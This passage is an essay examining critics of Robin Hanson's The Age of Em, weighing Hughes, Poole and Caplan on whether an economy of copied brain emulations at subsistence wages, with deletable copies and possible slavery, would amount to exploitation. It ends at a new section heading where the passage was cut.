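# Critics of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: would an economy of copied minds be mass exploitation?

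## Hanson's em economy and why Hanson does not call it a dystopia

A brain emulation, or "em" (an "upload" in older writing), is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) used standard economics and social science to forecast what society would look like once such copies were cheap to make. He expects billions and perhaps trillions of ems, living in a few hot, dense cities and mostly working long hours for little more than the cost of keeping them running. Several of his readers found this appalling. Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, thought the future in it "quite horrific for everyone involved". Hanson replied in a blog post, *Guardian on Age of Em*: "I don't now see the em world as appalling". Much of the disagreement over how to judge such a world is about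 whether a society can wrong people who work for bare subsistence when they agreed to do so and say they are content.

### What an em is

Making an em requires a scan fine enough to record a brain's cells and connections, a model of how each kind of cell handles signals, and a computer big enough to run the result. In his *Introduction* to the book, Hanson judges an em by its behaviour. A good enough em responds to what it sees and hears much as the original person would, so one could talk with it and "convince it to do useful jobs". He spends little time on whether ems are conscious and writes throughout as if they are. Any debate about their treatment has to start from the same assumption, because ems that felt nothing could not be exploited.

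Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, identifies three differences between ems and biological humans in his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex. First, ems have no natural body, so they need no food, never fall ill, and can live in virtual worlds where luxuries cost next to nothing. Second, they can run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences nearly three years in a calendar day. Third, anyone with the file and spare hardware can copy an em. The copy starts with the same memories, skills and character as the original, and the two diverge from then on. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one human a "clan".

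The scenario assumes that emulation arrives first, while other AI is still less than halfway to human ability. In 2026 that order looks wrong, because AI software already does a good deal of skilled work, while emulation has only reached the fruit fly. The company Eon Systems ran a fly's roughly 125,000 neurons in a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes the human brain's 86 billion neurons as still "out of reach". The moral question of how to judge a society that copies minds and pays them their running costs does not depend on which technology came first.

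### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

Skilled workers today earn more than unskilled ones largely because there are few of them and each takes decades to raise and train. Alexander illustrates how copying would end this. In his example, Google needs a thousand programmers who know the Ruby language. Instead of recruiting a thousand people, it finds one very able and very hard-working programmer and copies her a thousand times, so each additional copy requires only hardware and no further search or training.

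Competition among copies then sets the wage. Suppose hardware, energy and cooling for one em cost $100 a year and a programming job pays $300. A copy in that job would live very well, so some em makes another copy, which offers to do the work for $250. A third offers $200. Pay keeps falling until it is so close to $100 that one more copy could not cover its upkeep. Human populations grow too slowly for this to happen to programmers now, but Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that ems come out of factories "as fast as you can crank them out". He calls the outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow output.

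The wage premium for talent would mostly disappear, since a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on the economics site Econlib, Hanson reasons that em employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than employers do today, because lawyers would no longer cost more. No one would buy copies of most people's minds. Hanson expects most ems to descend from about a thousand humans, whom he compares in ability and drive to Olympic medalists, billionaires and heads of state.

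Hanson acknowledges that all this depends on enough ems being willing to copy themselves into low-paid jobs and not organising to keep wages up. A handful of willing people out of billions would be enough, because each could be copied many times. Hanson also allows that governments could stop the fall in wages by regulating copying, but only with strong global coordination and a degree of surveillance that he thinks would be hard to manage.

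It is less clear how close wages come to the floor. In Hanson's summary of the chapter, almost all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* criticized the book for leaving open whether ems earn 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and a commenter beneath it, evidently Hanson, guessed that 10 percent is typical. The difference matters to ems because it determines how much time they can take off. If a year's upkeep costs $100 and a year's work pays $400, an em can be idle for most of the year, but if the work pays $110, it can take only about a month off.

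### Who gets rich

Biological humans own the land, shares, patents and other assets from which the em economy grows. They can no longer earn wages, but they can live on their investments. Hanson expects the economy to double about once a month, so a modest pension fund that kept pace would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year. Humans' share of total wealth would still shrink as ems acquired property of their own. Anyone without assets would struggle to support themselves, and Hanson advises people to hold assets that do not depend on wages.

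Caplan, in a critical review on Econlib, thinks Hanson undersells how well humans would do under these assumptions, because they would be fabulously wealthy and, as the owners, ultimately in charge. But they might not stay that way. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each em generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, Caplan puts the chance of humans losing it within the year at around 40 percent. Hanson hopes ems would leave human property alone because their own retirees rely on the same laws.

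Ems do the work, for perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. At any moment most ems are "spurs", copies that an em splits off for a task of a few hours, after which they end or retire.

### The case for em life

Poverty among humans usually means hunger, cold, dirt, illness and early death, along with the contempt of richer neighbours. Hanson defends em life by arguing that ems could have low incomes without these hardships. In the section on quality of life, which Caplan quotes at length, he writes that poor ems "need not suffer" hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime, hard labour or sudden death. Ems would avoid most of these because they have no bodies. They would avoid sudden death because they can afford to archive themselves every five minutes of experienced time, so an em that had an accident would lose only a few minutes of memory. Automation would leave mostly jobs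 with some mental challenge, and ems would have very high-quality entertainment in their leisure time, when they had any.

He adds that most ems would be poor together, and that their poverty would therefore carry less shame than poverty does in a rich country. His own forecasts weaken this argument. Wages may be nearly equal in the em world, but Hanson predicts that faster ems will have higher status and that ems will sort themselves into distinct speed classes. Because running faster costs more money, an em would be able to tell how well another was doing from how fast it talked.

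Hanson also points out that almost every animal that ever lived has lived at subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few centuries ago and as a billion people still do. Caplan replies that no middle-class American parent would find this comforting if told that their child was headed for the same fate. He seems right about that, but the history works better as evidence that a life near subsistence can be worth living, which is the claim Hanson needs. Hanson concedes in the same book that "it can indeed be good to be rich". Bayesian Investor doubts that "poor" is the right word and suggests that one could equally describe ems as rich people with high living expenses.

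The arithmetic of em life differs most from ours in retirement. Ems need to retire because their minds grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries and younger copies then outcompete them. In Alexander's example, a year of computing at normal speed costs $100 and the em has saved only $10, enough for about five weeks. But the cost falls with speed, so a year at one-thousandth of normal speed costs 10 cents, exactly the annual interest on a $10 bond that pays 1 percent. The em can live on that interest for as long as the bond pays. To retire at full speed on the same terms, it would need $10,000. If wages really are 10 percent above subsistence, an em could save the $10 in a single year, and 1 percent is a low return in an economy that doubles every month.

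The drawback is that a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed experiences just under nine hours per calendar year. Hanson expects the whole em era to last a year or two before something stranger follows. If a war or a collapse then destroyed the computers, what he calls a "comfortable indefinite retirement" would have lasted less than a day for the retiree. An em that had worked at a thousand times human speed would retire at a thousandth of that, the ordinary human pace, and would experience the full year or two. Hanson acknowledges that slow retirees live only as long as em civilisation stays stable.

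Hanson concludes that "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." He thinks the em world also does well by a utilitarian count of how many creatures find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier. Caplan asked him to score whole futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson gave 2 to humanity continuing without any AI until it dies out naturally, and 5 to reaching the em stage. The second score is higher partly because he thinks a civilisation that gets as far as ems has a decent chance of continuing further.

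Hanson offers readers who still recoil advice more than argument. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reproduces a passage in which he compares them to parents who are thinking of disowning a child. Such parents may be right, he says, but they should first study the child's life and opinions. Readers should likewise try to see the em era as its typical residents would, find out what those residents enjoy and take pride in, and listen to their criticisms of our time. If someone does all that and still wants to disown these descendants, Hanson writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong".

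### Two kinds of exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and it distinguishes cases that harm the victim from cases that benefit both sides. Harmful exploitation, such as coercive sex trafficking, leaves the victim worse off than before and usually happens by force or without consent. The victim can fully agree to mutually beneficial exploitation. If a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, the seller has taken advantage of her thirst. She is far better off than she would have been with no sale, but worse off than she would have been with a fair one.

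Hanson's defence of em life mostly addresses whether ems are forced or harmed. Their freedom from pain and their own good opinion of their lives are reasons to think that an em is better off existing on these terms than not existing. Most ems would remember agreeing to the purpose they serve. Hanson grants that em slavery is possible, but expects low wages to leave little profit in it. If these forecasts hold, the typical em is neither forced to work nor harmed by the work.

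Fairness is a separate matter, since a worker can be cheerful, well entertained and underpaid. The encyclopedia describes an employee whose labour is worth $10 an hour to an employer. The employee could survive on $2 an hour and accepts $3 because he has no other option. The job creates a gain of $8 an hour, of which the employer keeps $7. Even if the employee loves the job, that would not settle whether the split is fair.

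Hanson could answer this charge from his economics, though not from his picture of em comfort. He expects em employers to compete fiercely too, and wages to take a larger share of world income than they do now. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that a fair price is what a competitive market would set without undue pressure or one-sided information. Em wages nearly meet that test, unless the prospect of ceasing to run counts as undue pressure, which it well might.

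The economist John Roemer looked instead at who owns what. He asked, roughly, whether workers would gain and owners lose if the workers could leave with an equal share of society's assets. Ems would gain at first, because they would own the hardware they would otherwise rent. The gain would not last if copying continued, since each new copy would shrink the shares. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson made the related point that abundance for everyone requires strict limits on population growth, which benefit those who already exist at the expense of those who do not yet. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks redistribution alone would cure em poverty, but it does not show that the starting point, with humans owning everything and ems owning nothing, was fair.

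Most philosophers of exploitation hold that a deal can be wrong even when both sides gain from it and agree to it. Benjamin Ferguson disputes this in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* and argues that valid consent may make many of the standard cases permissible. If he is right, the charge of unfair pay loses most of its force against Hanson, provided that the ems' consent is valid. That is a lot to assume, because the minds that would agree were the ones copied in large numbers.

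## Hughes and Poole: poverty, deletion and the consent of copied workers

The bioethicist James Hughes objected to this filtering of minds twelve years before *The Age of Em* came out. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he criticized Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), a magazine essay on how cheap copying would affect wages, and called the future it described a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and protested on a transhumanist mailing list. A journal that Hughes edited later published their emails as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). The exchange showed that some of Hughes's criticism was mistaken. For instance, he had described a successful few ruling over the other ems, which Hanson had not predicted. His objection to the selection still stands, because Hanson agrees that it would happen.

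### Selection for willingness

The 1994 essay explains the process through a contract lawyer who has become an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for its life to be worth living. She keeps agreeing to further copies until pay falls to the lowest figure she would accept. Other lawyers have higher minimums and stop sooner, so a large share of contract lawyers end up as copies of her. Lenders speed this up. A new copy needs a loan to buy its hardware, and Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they are the most likely to repay.

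Selection for willingness does not require anyone to change their mind. Suppose 999 of the first thousand ems would insist on a minimum wage and one would not. If the 999 make ten copies each and the other makes a million, about 99 percent of the population would not insist on a minimum wage.

Hughes asked how this differed from "a radical Social Darwinism" that eliminates everyone who might want unions or minimum wage laws. "Eliminates" is too strong, because nobody kills the reluctant, and Hanson expects them to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". But Hughes is right about the political effect, because the people who would have voted for better terms become a tiny minority.

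Selection also weakens the part of Hanson's defence of em life that relies on the ems' own good opinion of it. In a population filtered this way, nearly everyone would accept the terms, fair or not. Their acceptance is still some evidence about their welfare, because an em's enjoyment of its life is real even if selection made such ems common, but it is much weaker evidence about fairness.

### Hughes's remedies and what they would cost

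Hughes thought that laws could stop the slide. Under his proposals, no em could work more than 50 hours a week, even if everyone took the stimulant modafinil. Employers could not use drugs or chips to make workers loyal, a practice he compared to serfdom and company towns. Every em would keep at least 30 percent of its processing time for its own unpaid enrichment. He also wanted limits on copying, a basic income, and regulation to slow the transition.

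Hanson first replied that his essay was a forecast. Economists usually begin with the simplest model, which tends to have little regulation, and then add policies to see what changes. He had left out most policies because he was unsure about them, and he complained that Hughes took the omission for hostility. In his closing remarks, Hughes accepted the assurance but remained sceptical, with some reason, because the essay advises politicians to tax copies rather than forbid them and argues against trying to delay the transition.

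Hanson's stronger reply was that high wages would prevent most ems from existing. Copying drives pay down, so pay stays high only if something stops the copying. Hughes agreed, and compared this to laws that send children to school instead of to the fields, which also reduce the economic incentive to have children.

Hanson used an example to show how hard a high minimum wage would be to enforce. Hardware for one em costs $1 a year, and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An em named John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Paying them legally would cost $1,000,000 a year. If he instead makes 10,000 copies of himself and pays only for their hardware, he spends $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers. Hanson presumes that the copies would not report John, so the authorities would have to inspect every computer that could run an em efficiently, or estimate how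 many workers each product must have needed. They would also have to prevent "free wage zones" anywhere in the world, which would require global governance. Hughes agreed about global governance, but he thought that better technology would make enforcement cheaper, as automatic speed detection has for traffic laws, and that voters should decide how much surveillance to accept.

The example depends on a hundredfold gap between the legal wage and the cost of hardware, and some of Hughes's proposals were much milder. Under the 30 percent rule, an em that would otherwise work every hour it runs has to earn its whole upkeep in 70 percent of those hours, so its labour costs about 43 percent more. An employer who broke the rule would save 30 percent of the wage bill, whereas John Smith saves 99 percent. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising em wages more than tenfold, and a 43 percent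 rise is far smaller than that. His argument works well against making ems rich by law but is much weaker against giving them time off.

Hanson also asked who would pay for Hughes's redistribution and who would receive it. In dollar terms, the poorest are the ems that a limit on copying keeps out of existence. Among existing ems, copies of the most willing people have the least money each, but their clan may be the richest because it has the most members. Biological humans have far higher incomes than ems but also cost far more to keep alive, so some may be poorer relative to their needs. Hanson thought humans had a weaker claim to help if they could become ems, which are cheaper to support, but refused.

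Hughes at first answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you". When Hanson pressed him, he admitted that the question about clans was serious and suggested a legislature with two houses, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Hanson's question matters for taxes because, as his essay noted, a tax on ems to compensate humans for lost wages would take from poor individuals and give to richer ones. It matters less for limits on working hours, which would protect any em with a job, however one defines the poor.

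### Do possible people count?

Much of this disagreement is about whose interests count. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so a limit on copying wrongs nobody. Hanson thinks it is good to create someone whose life is worth living, just as he is glad that others created him. He therefore sees preventing vast numbers of ems from existing as a real drawback of any policy that greatly raises their wages, although he added that it "need not be decisive".

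Hughes asked whether this led to the "repugnant conclusion", the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. The claim follows if one ranks populations by total welfare. A thousand ems with a welfare of 50 each total 50,000, while 100,000 ems with a welfare of 1 each total 100,000. Hanson replied that the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him.

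Even on this view, more copies are not always better. If em lives were barely worth living, a small improvement in each could outweigh a large fall in their number. Raising each em's welfare from 1 to 2, for example, would make up for losing half the population. Hanson thinks typical em lives are well above that level, so the gain from shorter hours would be proportionally smaller. But he still needs to compare the value of the free time with the value of the lost lives, and total welfare could be higher under Hughes's rules.

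The science fiction writer David Brin, whose comments appeared with the Hanson and Hughes debate, pointed out that ems might disagree with both men. Ems adapted to a world of rapid copying would probably think it moral to copy themselves whenever possible and immoral for the computers' owners to stop them.

### Poole's threat of murder

In his 2016 Guardian review of *The Age of Em*, Steven Poole imagined someone announcing that they would upload his mind into a robot and then destroy his body. "I will take this as a threat of murder", he wrote. The first ems would have human minds, so they might react the same way. If they did, many of the customs Hanson predicts would never develop.

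Hanson replied that not everyone has to share Poole's feelings. He agreed that the first scans would destroy the brain, but said the few people willing to undergo them would be enough to fill the em economy. If there were only a few, he added, they would each "earn trillions".

This is a good answer to Poole's forecast. Hanson had already applied the same reasoning to deletion in his 1994 essay. He argued that many people would refuse to make a copy that was likely to run out of money and lose its hardware. Others would think deletion hardly worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and selection would favour them. Alexander writes on Slate Star Codex that whether they are right is "almost irrelevant", because the ems who think this way will be the ones who volunteer.

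Selection for ems who don't see deletion as death does matter to the moral objection. If deleting a copy kills someone, an economy full of these ems kills trillions of people who are mistaken about their own deaths. Their number is no evidence that they are right, since selection would multiply them either way. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, a 2017 TED talk, Hanson describes two attitudes that a short-term copy might take. It could think of itself as a creature with a short life and hate that, or as part of a larger being that will not remember this part. He expects ems to take the second attitude because it helps them get along, which may well explain why they would believe it but does not make it true.

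The comparison with a forgotten party has some merit, because an hour after copying, nearly everything the copy knows and cares about also exists in the original, so deletion destroys very little that is unique. But the comparison fits badly with what Hanson told Hughes. He leaned towards treating copies as separate individuals, because they would diverge quickly, and he counted the ems that regulation prevents as lives lost. If a copy is a separate life from the start, it is hard to see why deleting it should count only as forgetting part of another life.

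Hanson could answer that copies take time to diverge, so a copy is a separate individual after a year but not after an hour. But then hour-long copies should not count as extra lives either. Many spurs last only about an hour, so this answer would reduce the number of lives Hanson thinks regulation would prevent.

### A thousand workers and one holiday

Alexander's review presents the hardest case for consent. In it, a company wants its ems at work every day, but the ems want frequent holidays. So the company keeps one "trunk" em on holiday, makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant leisure and cheerfully gives a full day's work. Hanson's TED talk has a similar case, in which an em remembers working two hours a day for twenty years, although its copies have been working well over 99 percent of the time.

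Over a year, Alexander's version produces 8,760 hours of holiday for the trunk and 8.76 million hours of work for its copies. Each of the 365,000 copies lives for one day and works the whole time. No one remembers the work, because everyone who did it is gone. If an interviewer asked the trunk about its life, it would say that life was wonderful, and so would a copy at the start of its shift. Only a copy near the end of its 24 hours could describe the work that makes up almost all of the total time. Hanson advises seeing the em world as its typical residents see it, but their answers would depend on when they were asked. In the preface to an interview with Hanson, Nikola Danaylov complained that the book is an "efficiency utopia" whose ems live to work, as these copies literally do.

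Suppose the trunk understands the scheme and agrees to it every evening, so that each copy remembers agreeing. If the trunk thinks it is equally likely to wake up as any of the 1,001, it is accepting a 1 in 1,001 chance of a holiday, which is a harsh bargain but at least concerns its own future. If it expects to remain the trunk, it is agreeing that a thousand others will work so that it can rest. The second expectation comes more easily, because the trunk woke up on holiday every morning it can remember. Each copy has those same memories when it wakes up at work.

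Even if an em gives informed consent before it is copied, the copy may decide after twenty hours that it does not want to be deleted. Someone who changes their mind about an employment contract can usually still quit. Hanson writes in his chapter summaries that ems usually have a right to suicide and that ems who can veto copies feel a stronger ownership of their existence, but neither right would help a copy that wanted to go on living.

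Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, suggests looking for the smallest changes to Hanson's assumptions that would transform the outcome, and asks what it would take "to make lives precious". One possible change is to let each copy choose slow retirement over deletion. The retiree in Alexander's example needed $10 in savings, far more than a one-day copy could earn, but the example assumed 1 percent interest. If savings grew as fast as Hanson's em economy, slightly over 1 cent would be enough. A copy that costs $100 a year to run and earns 10 percent more than that would have nearly 3 cents left after one day, enough for a very slow retirement. If the copy wanted to retire, its employer could hardly claim that deletion was necessary to save money.

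Scanning children is a more basic problem for Hanson's reply to Poole. In *The Future of Slavery*, a blog post about his dispute with Caplan, Hanson says that the first ems come from high-earning adult volunteers and that "destructive scans of the most promising young children" follow soon after. In 1994 he thought that children's brains would be too hard to emulate at first and that children would be a poor investment. In *The Age of Em*, he expects later scans to be of young people because they learn better.

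A young child cannot give informed consent to a scan that destroys its brain. Parents might consent on its behalf, but they are usually allowed to approve drastic procedures only for the child's own good, and here investors would have much to gain. The resulting em could agree as an adult to further copying, but it could never go back and refuse the scan. If ems scanned as children outcompeted those scanned as adult volunteers, much of the em population might descend from people who never agreed to become ems.

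### Willingness that someone else arranged

Suppose instead that every em descends from an informed adult who happily accepted these terms. In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks whether a worker's willingness is enough when the worker was created to be willing. Bales considers AIs that have moral status, want only to serve humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves, because everything they want depends on what some human wants, and their makers gave them these desires to suit themselves.

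Bales uses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele to show why the origin of a desire matters. Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is a more relaxed one. Their dean has Beth hypnotised so that she works as hard as Ann. Beth now has much the same motives as Ann, but they are not her own in the way Ann's are.

Most ems are more like Ann, because their willingness to work comes from an ordinary human life. They also have friends, spouses and interests, and Bales distinguishes willing servants from people who serve to earn a wage. The argument therefore does not show that selecting for willingness impairs an em's autonomy. It would apply more directly to drugs or edits that made a reluctant em willing. Still, by replacing the whole department with copies of Ann, a dean could ensure that no one like Beth was there to complain, without hypnotising anyone.

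Deletion makes some ems more like the workers Bales has in mind. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza especially worry about AI that would "cheerfully sacrifice itself" for its creators' benefit. Bales agrees that a being willing to give up its existence for someone's trivial desire seems to lack self-respect. A spur that ends after an hour of routine legal work looks like such a case, unless Hanson is right that it loses only that hour.

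Bales also discusses the defence that these workers are better off than if they had never existed, which is close to Hanson's argument about possible people. In a counterexample from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child only to sell it into slavery. Bales and Kavka both think this is wrong even if the child's life is worth living. If so, an em being glad to exist does not excuse whatever terms its creator chose. Hanson could accept this and reply that paid ems who agreed to their work are very different from the child.

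The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that criminal law should not prevent people from creating artificial servants with humanlike moral status, except perhaps extremely servile ones, even though creating them may well be immoral. Applied to ems, his argument would count against criminal penalties for copying, but not against Hughes's 50-hour week, which restricts what employers can do with ems who already exist.

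## Caplan: ems would be slaves

Hughes and Poole argued with Hanson about what an em's agreement to its work is worth, but Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics, thinks most ems would never get the chance to agree. On Econlib in June 2016, he asked why employers would copy anyone except the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life. He also asked why employers would not threaten these copies with the hunger, pain and sudden death that Hanson says ems need not suffer. Hanson took Caplan to mean that all ems would be fully slaves with no human personality. Caplan corrected him in a post that July, saying that "a large majority" of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

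### From copying to slavery

Caplan's argument has five steps:

1. Most people would not see ems as human, so legal systems would not either.
2. Humans would decide whose brains to copy and what the copies wake up to. Without moral or legal barriers they would do whatever paid best, and they could choose slavery.
3. Apart from those barriers, an owner has only one selfish reason not to enslave workers, which is not knowing how much each can do. This is truer still if the owner can pick docile people to begin with.
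4. Copying removes that ignorance, because an owner can test some copies and apply the results to the rest.
5. Nothing later loosens the owners' control. Kindness costs more as ems multiply, and ems bred for docility, like farm animals, are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

Caplan bases the first step on evolution. Empathy developed to help humans cooperate, and we extend only a little of it to other mammals. Caplan expects ems to get even less, about as much as videogame characters, and cites Twilight Zone episodes in which people turn on someone who turns out to be a machine. This is thin evidence. The first ems would also have families, who might well see an em as all that was left of their relative.

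Slaves are protected by their owner's ignorance of how much each of them can produce, which makes quotas hard to set. In Caplan's example, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 percent of the workforce. If the owner instead sets a quota that everyone can meet, the most able can slack off. With ems, the owner can make a few dozen copies of one worker, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel" and see what they achieve. If they manage 100 contracts a week, the owner can demand 98 from every later copy and treat any shortfall as slacking.

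Hanson objected that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical labour. Caplan replied that the research behind Hanson's claim covers workers who are free to quit, and that terror motivates people who can't quit, even in complex tasks. His example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose top scientists, he said, feared execution if they failed and reached their goal quickly. He said Soviet and Nazi labour camps produced little because their purpose was to crush enemies. The Soviet scientists show that frightened people can do difficult work, but it is less clear that fear made them better at it. American scientists who were free to quit had built the bomb first, and the Soviet team worked from stolen American designs.

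Caplan is not appalled by his own forecast, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. If they are not, he thinks the result would be "a great outcome", in which humans are rich and safe and ems feel no more pain than "paper in a paper-shredder". If they are conscious, he thinks their lives would be "hard, if not hellish". His argument is therefore a moral objection to the em world only for people who share Hanson's assumption that ems would be conscious. One reader replied that torture could hardly reveal an em's abilities unless the em were conscious. But a faithful emulation would plead and work harder under torture whether or not it felt anything, so owners who were wrong about consciousness would not find out by watching their ems.

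### An audit of five pages

Caplan (2016) wrote that if ems are robot-like slaves, at least 90 percent of the details in *The Age of Em* are wrong. Hanson did not think docility mattered so much to the book and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan used a random number generator, which gave pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he went through them passage by passage and lowered his estimate to "only 80% wrong".

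Many of Caplan's objections rest on the premise that ems would be slaves. Hanson predicts that ems will organise themselves into clans, and Caplan answers that they would belong to their owners' teams. Hanson suggests that ems, who never get physically sick, might plead temporary mental illness to escape social obligations, but Caplan thinks robot-like ems would not make excuses. On wealth, Caplan wrote that "Humans own ems, ems own nothing", which leaves less room for exceptions than "a large majority" does.

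In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson scored the same pages differently. He set aside four of the 23 passages, two because Caplan had misread them and two because Caplan had disputed only a word or given no verdict. Of the other 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected 12, or 63 percent. Six of those rejections depended on ems being robot-like, a premise that neither count tests. The remaining six are just under a third of the 19.

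### Who would volunteer?

Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or die against their will. He expects them to be high-earning volunteers living in a world that forbids slavery, who would be very unlikely to agree to become property.

This makes it harder for slavery to start, but does little to stop it from spreading. Hanson concedes in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allowed slavery and "even one productive em is enslaved", copies of it could fill a whole slave sector. He had answered Poole by saying that a few willing people are enough, however many others refuse, and by the same reasoning one captive is enough. A thief would need to steal only one good lawyer's file, and the children whom Hanson expects investors to scan soon afterwards could not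 bargain at all. After that, ems would depend on the law or on economics to stay free, and Hanson relies mainly on economics.

### Does slavery pay?

Hanson and Caplan disagree about why slavery is rare today. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson guessed that Caplan thinks only sympathy stops the United States from invading and enslaving Canada. Caplan called this incorrect, saying that there are also prudential reasons, but that Americans would not do it even if it were profitable. He thinks conscience prevents a good deal of profitable slavery, whereas Hanson thinks most slavery would be unprofitable.

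Hanson starts his case by treating control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which people have divided in four ways. Under full control, the owner holds all three and uses threats of pain to force particular actions, as in galleys, mines and cotton fields. Under mixed control, more common for domestic slaves and complex jobs, slaves decide many details, rarely suffer pain and keep some income, which they might eventually use to buy their freedom. Under debt, the worker owes a fixed sum or a share of income but otherwise chooses a job and a home. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates, often in return for a debt.

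Hanson argues that full control works best when the work is simple and easy to watch. An owner can weigh the cotton a slave picks, but a lawyer can do a job badly without anyone noticing for months, so the lawyer needs a reason to do it well. Most em jobs would be complex, and Hanson thinks debt would give investors nearly everything slavery could without hurting motivation. He still expects some slavery if the law allows it, because "the em world is big, with many corners".

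Both economists accept that owners treated artisan slaves less harshly than field slaves. Caplan thinks this was because owners did not know how much an artisan could produce. If he is right, artisan ems would lose that protection as soon as their owners could run test copies. If Hanson is right that harsh treatment spoils complex work, owners would learn from the tests only how badly a frightened artisan performs. It is hard to separate these explanations using historical evidence, because no slave owner has had the information Caplan describes. Em employers could settle the question by threatening one set of copies, paying another and comparing the results.

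### Would owners want docile workers?

Hanson thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with pain. He asked who believes torture would make these people more productive in the long run. Caplan replied that he thinks "exactly that" would happen if they were not free to quit.

In the personality research that Hanson consulted, docile people tend to be less open and more neurotic, and neuroticism lowers productivity. He found no data on whether slave buyers in the American South paid extra for docility, but they did pay extra for something similar, a guarantee that a slave would not run away.

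In a note dated 28 July 2016, Hanson argued that owners would put docility ahead of other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and costly. He concluded that slavery brings either expensive rebellions or workers who lack initiative and creativity, and that free workers have the advantage in both cases. Caplan answers that docile slaves save their owners the cost of torturing and scaring them, and that this is why Southern owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers".

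Hanson's dilemma assumes that docile people are much worse at the work. They may be on average, but an owner needs only one person in billions who is both brilliant and compliant, and Hanson himself forecasts that employers will search for such rare combinations. Docility is also a problem for Caplan, because owners would not need to threaten horrible pain to make an em work if it was content to serve. As owners get better at selecting for docility, Caplan's scenario looks less like a labour camp and more like the willing servitude that Bales describes. Owners could also avoid threats by controlling an em's reward centre directly, which Scott Alexander considers worse than slavery.

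In *Play Will Persist*, Hanson gives another reason to doubt that competition would make ems robot-like. Young animals spend an estimated 2 to 15 percent of their daily calories on play, which also makes them easier prey, so play must bring large benefits, such as practice and trust. Humans kept playing through the millennia when they lived at subsistence. This is good evidence that long-lived ems would play too, but weaker evidence that a copy that exists for an afternoon would, because the original can do the playing.

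### The record of the American South

Hanson also argued from history that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and put them at about 10 percent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) called this "simply incorrect". Slaves were at least 25 percent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 percent in South Carolina.

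The correction makes history less reassuring than Hanson suggests, because a commercial society with good records and working courts had places where most people were slaves. It does not affect his claim that slavery suits simple work, because most of those slaves lived on plantations.

Another of Hansen's corrections, about credit, matters more for ems. Hanson had asked why Southern owners did not turn their slaves into debtors. He suggested that credit markets might have failed, but thought it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen points out that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. This supports Hanson's preferred explanation but undermines one of his reasons for optimism. He argued that better credit markets discourage slavery, and that credit markets would keep improving in the em world.

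Hansen also disputed the claim that white men fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies. In one set of interviews with former slaves, as many as 10 percent told African American interviewers that their father was white. Such sexual abuse is hard to explain as a way of getting more work done.

Hanson later concluded that much of the cruelty had little to do with output. *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* describes a collection of slave owners' advice to one another from the mid-1800s. The collection gave him the impression that most threats of pain enforced rules about when to sleep, how to wash, whom to marry and where to go to church. Overseers with too much discretion caused further suffering. He reasons that competition will increase such close management if it is efficient and reduce it if it is wasteful. But Southern planters still beat people for breaking household rules, even though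 they sold cotton in a competitive world market.

### Watching a fast worker

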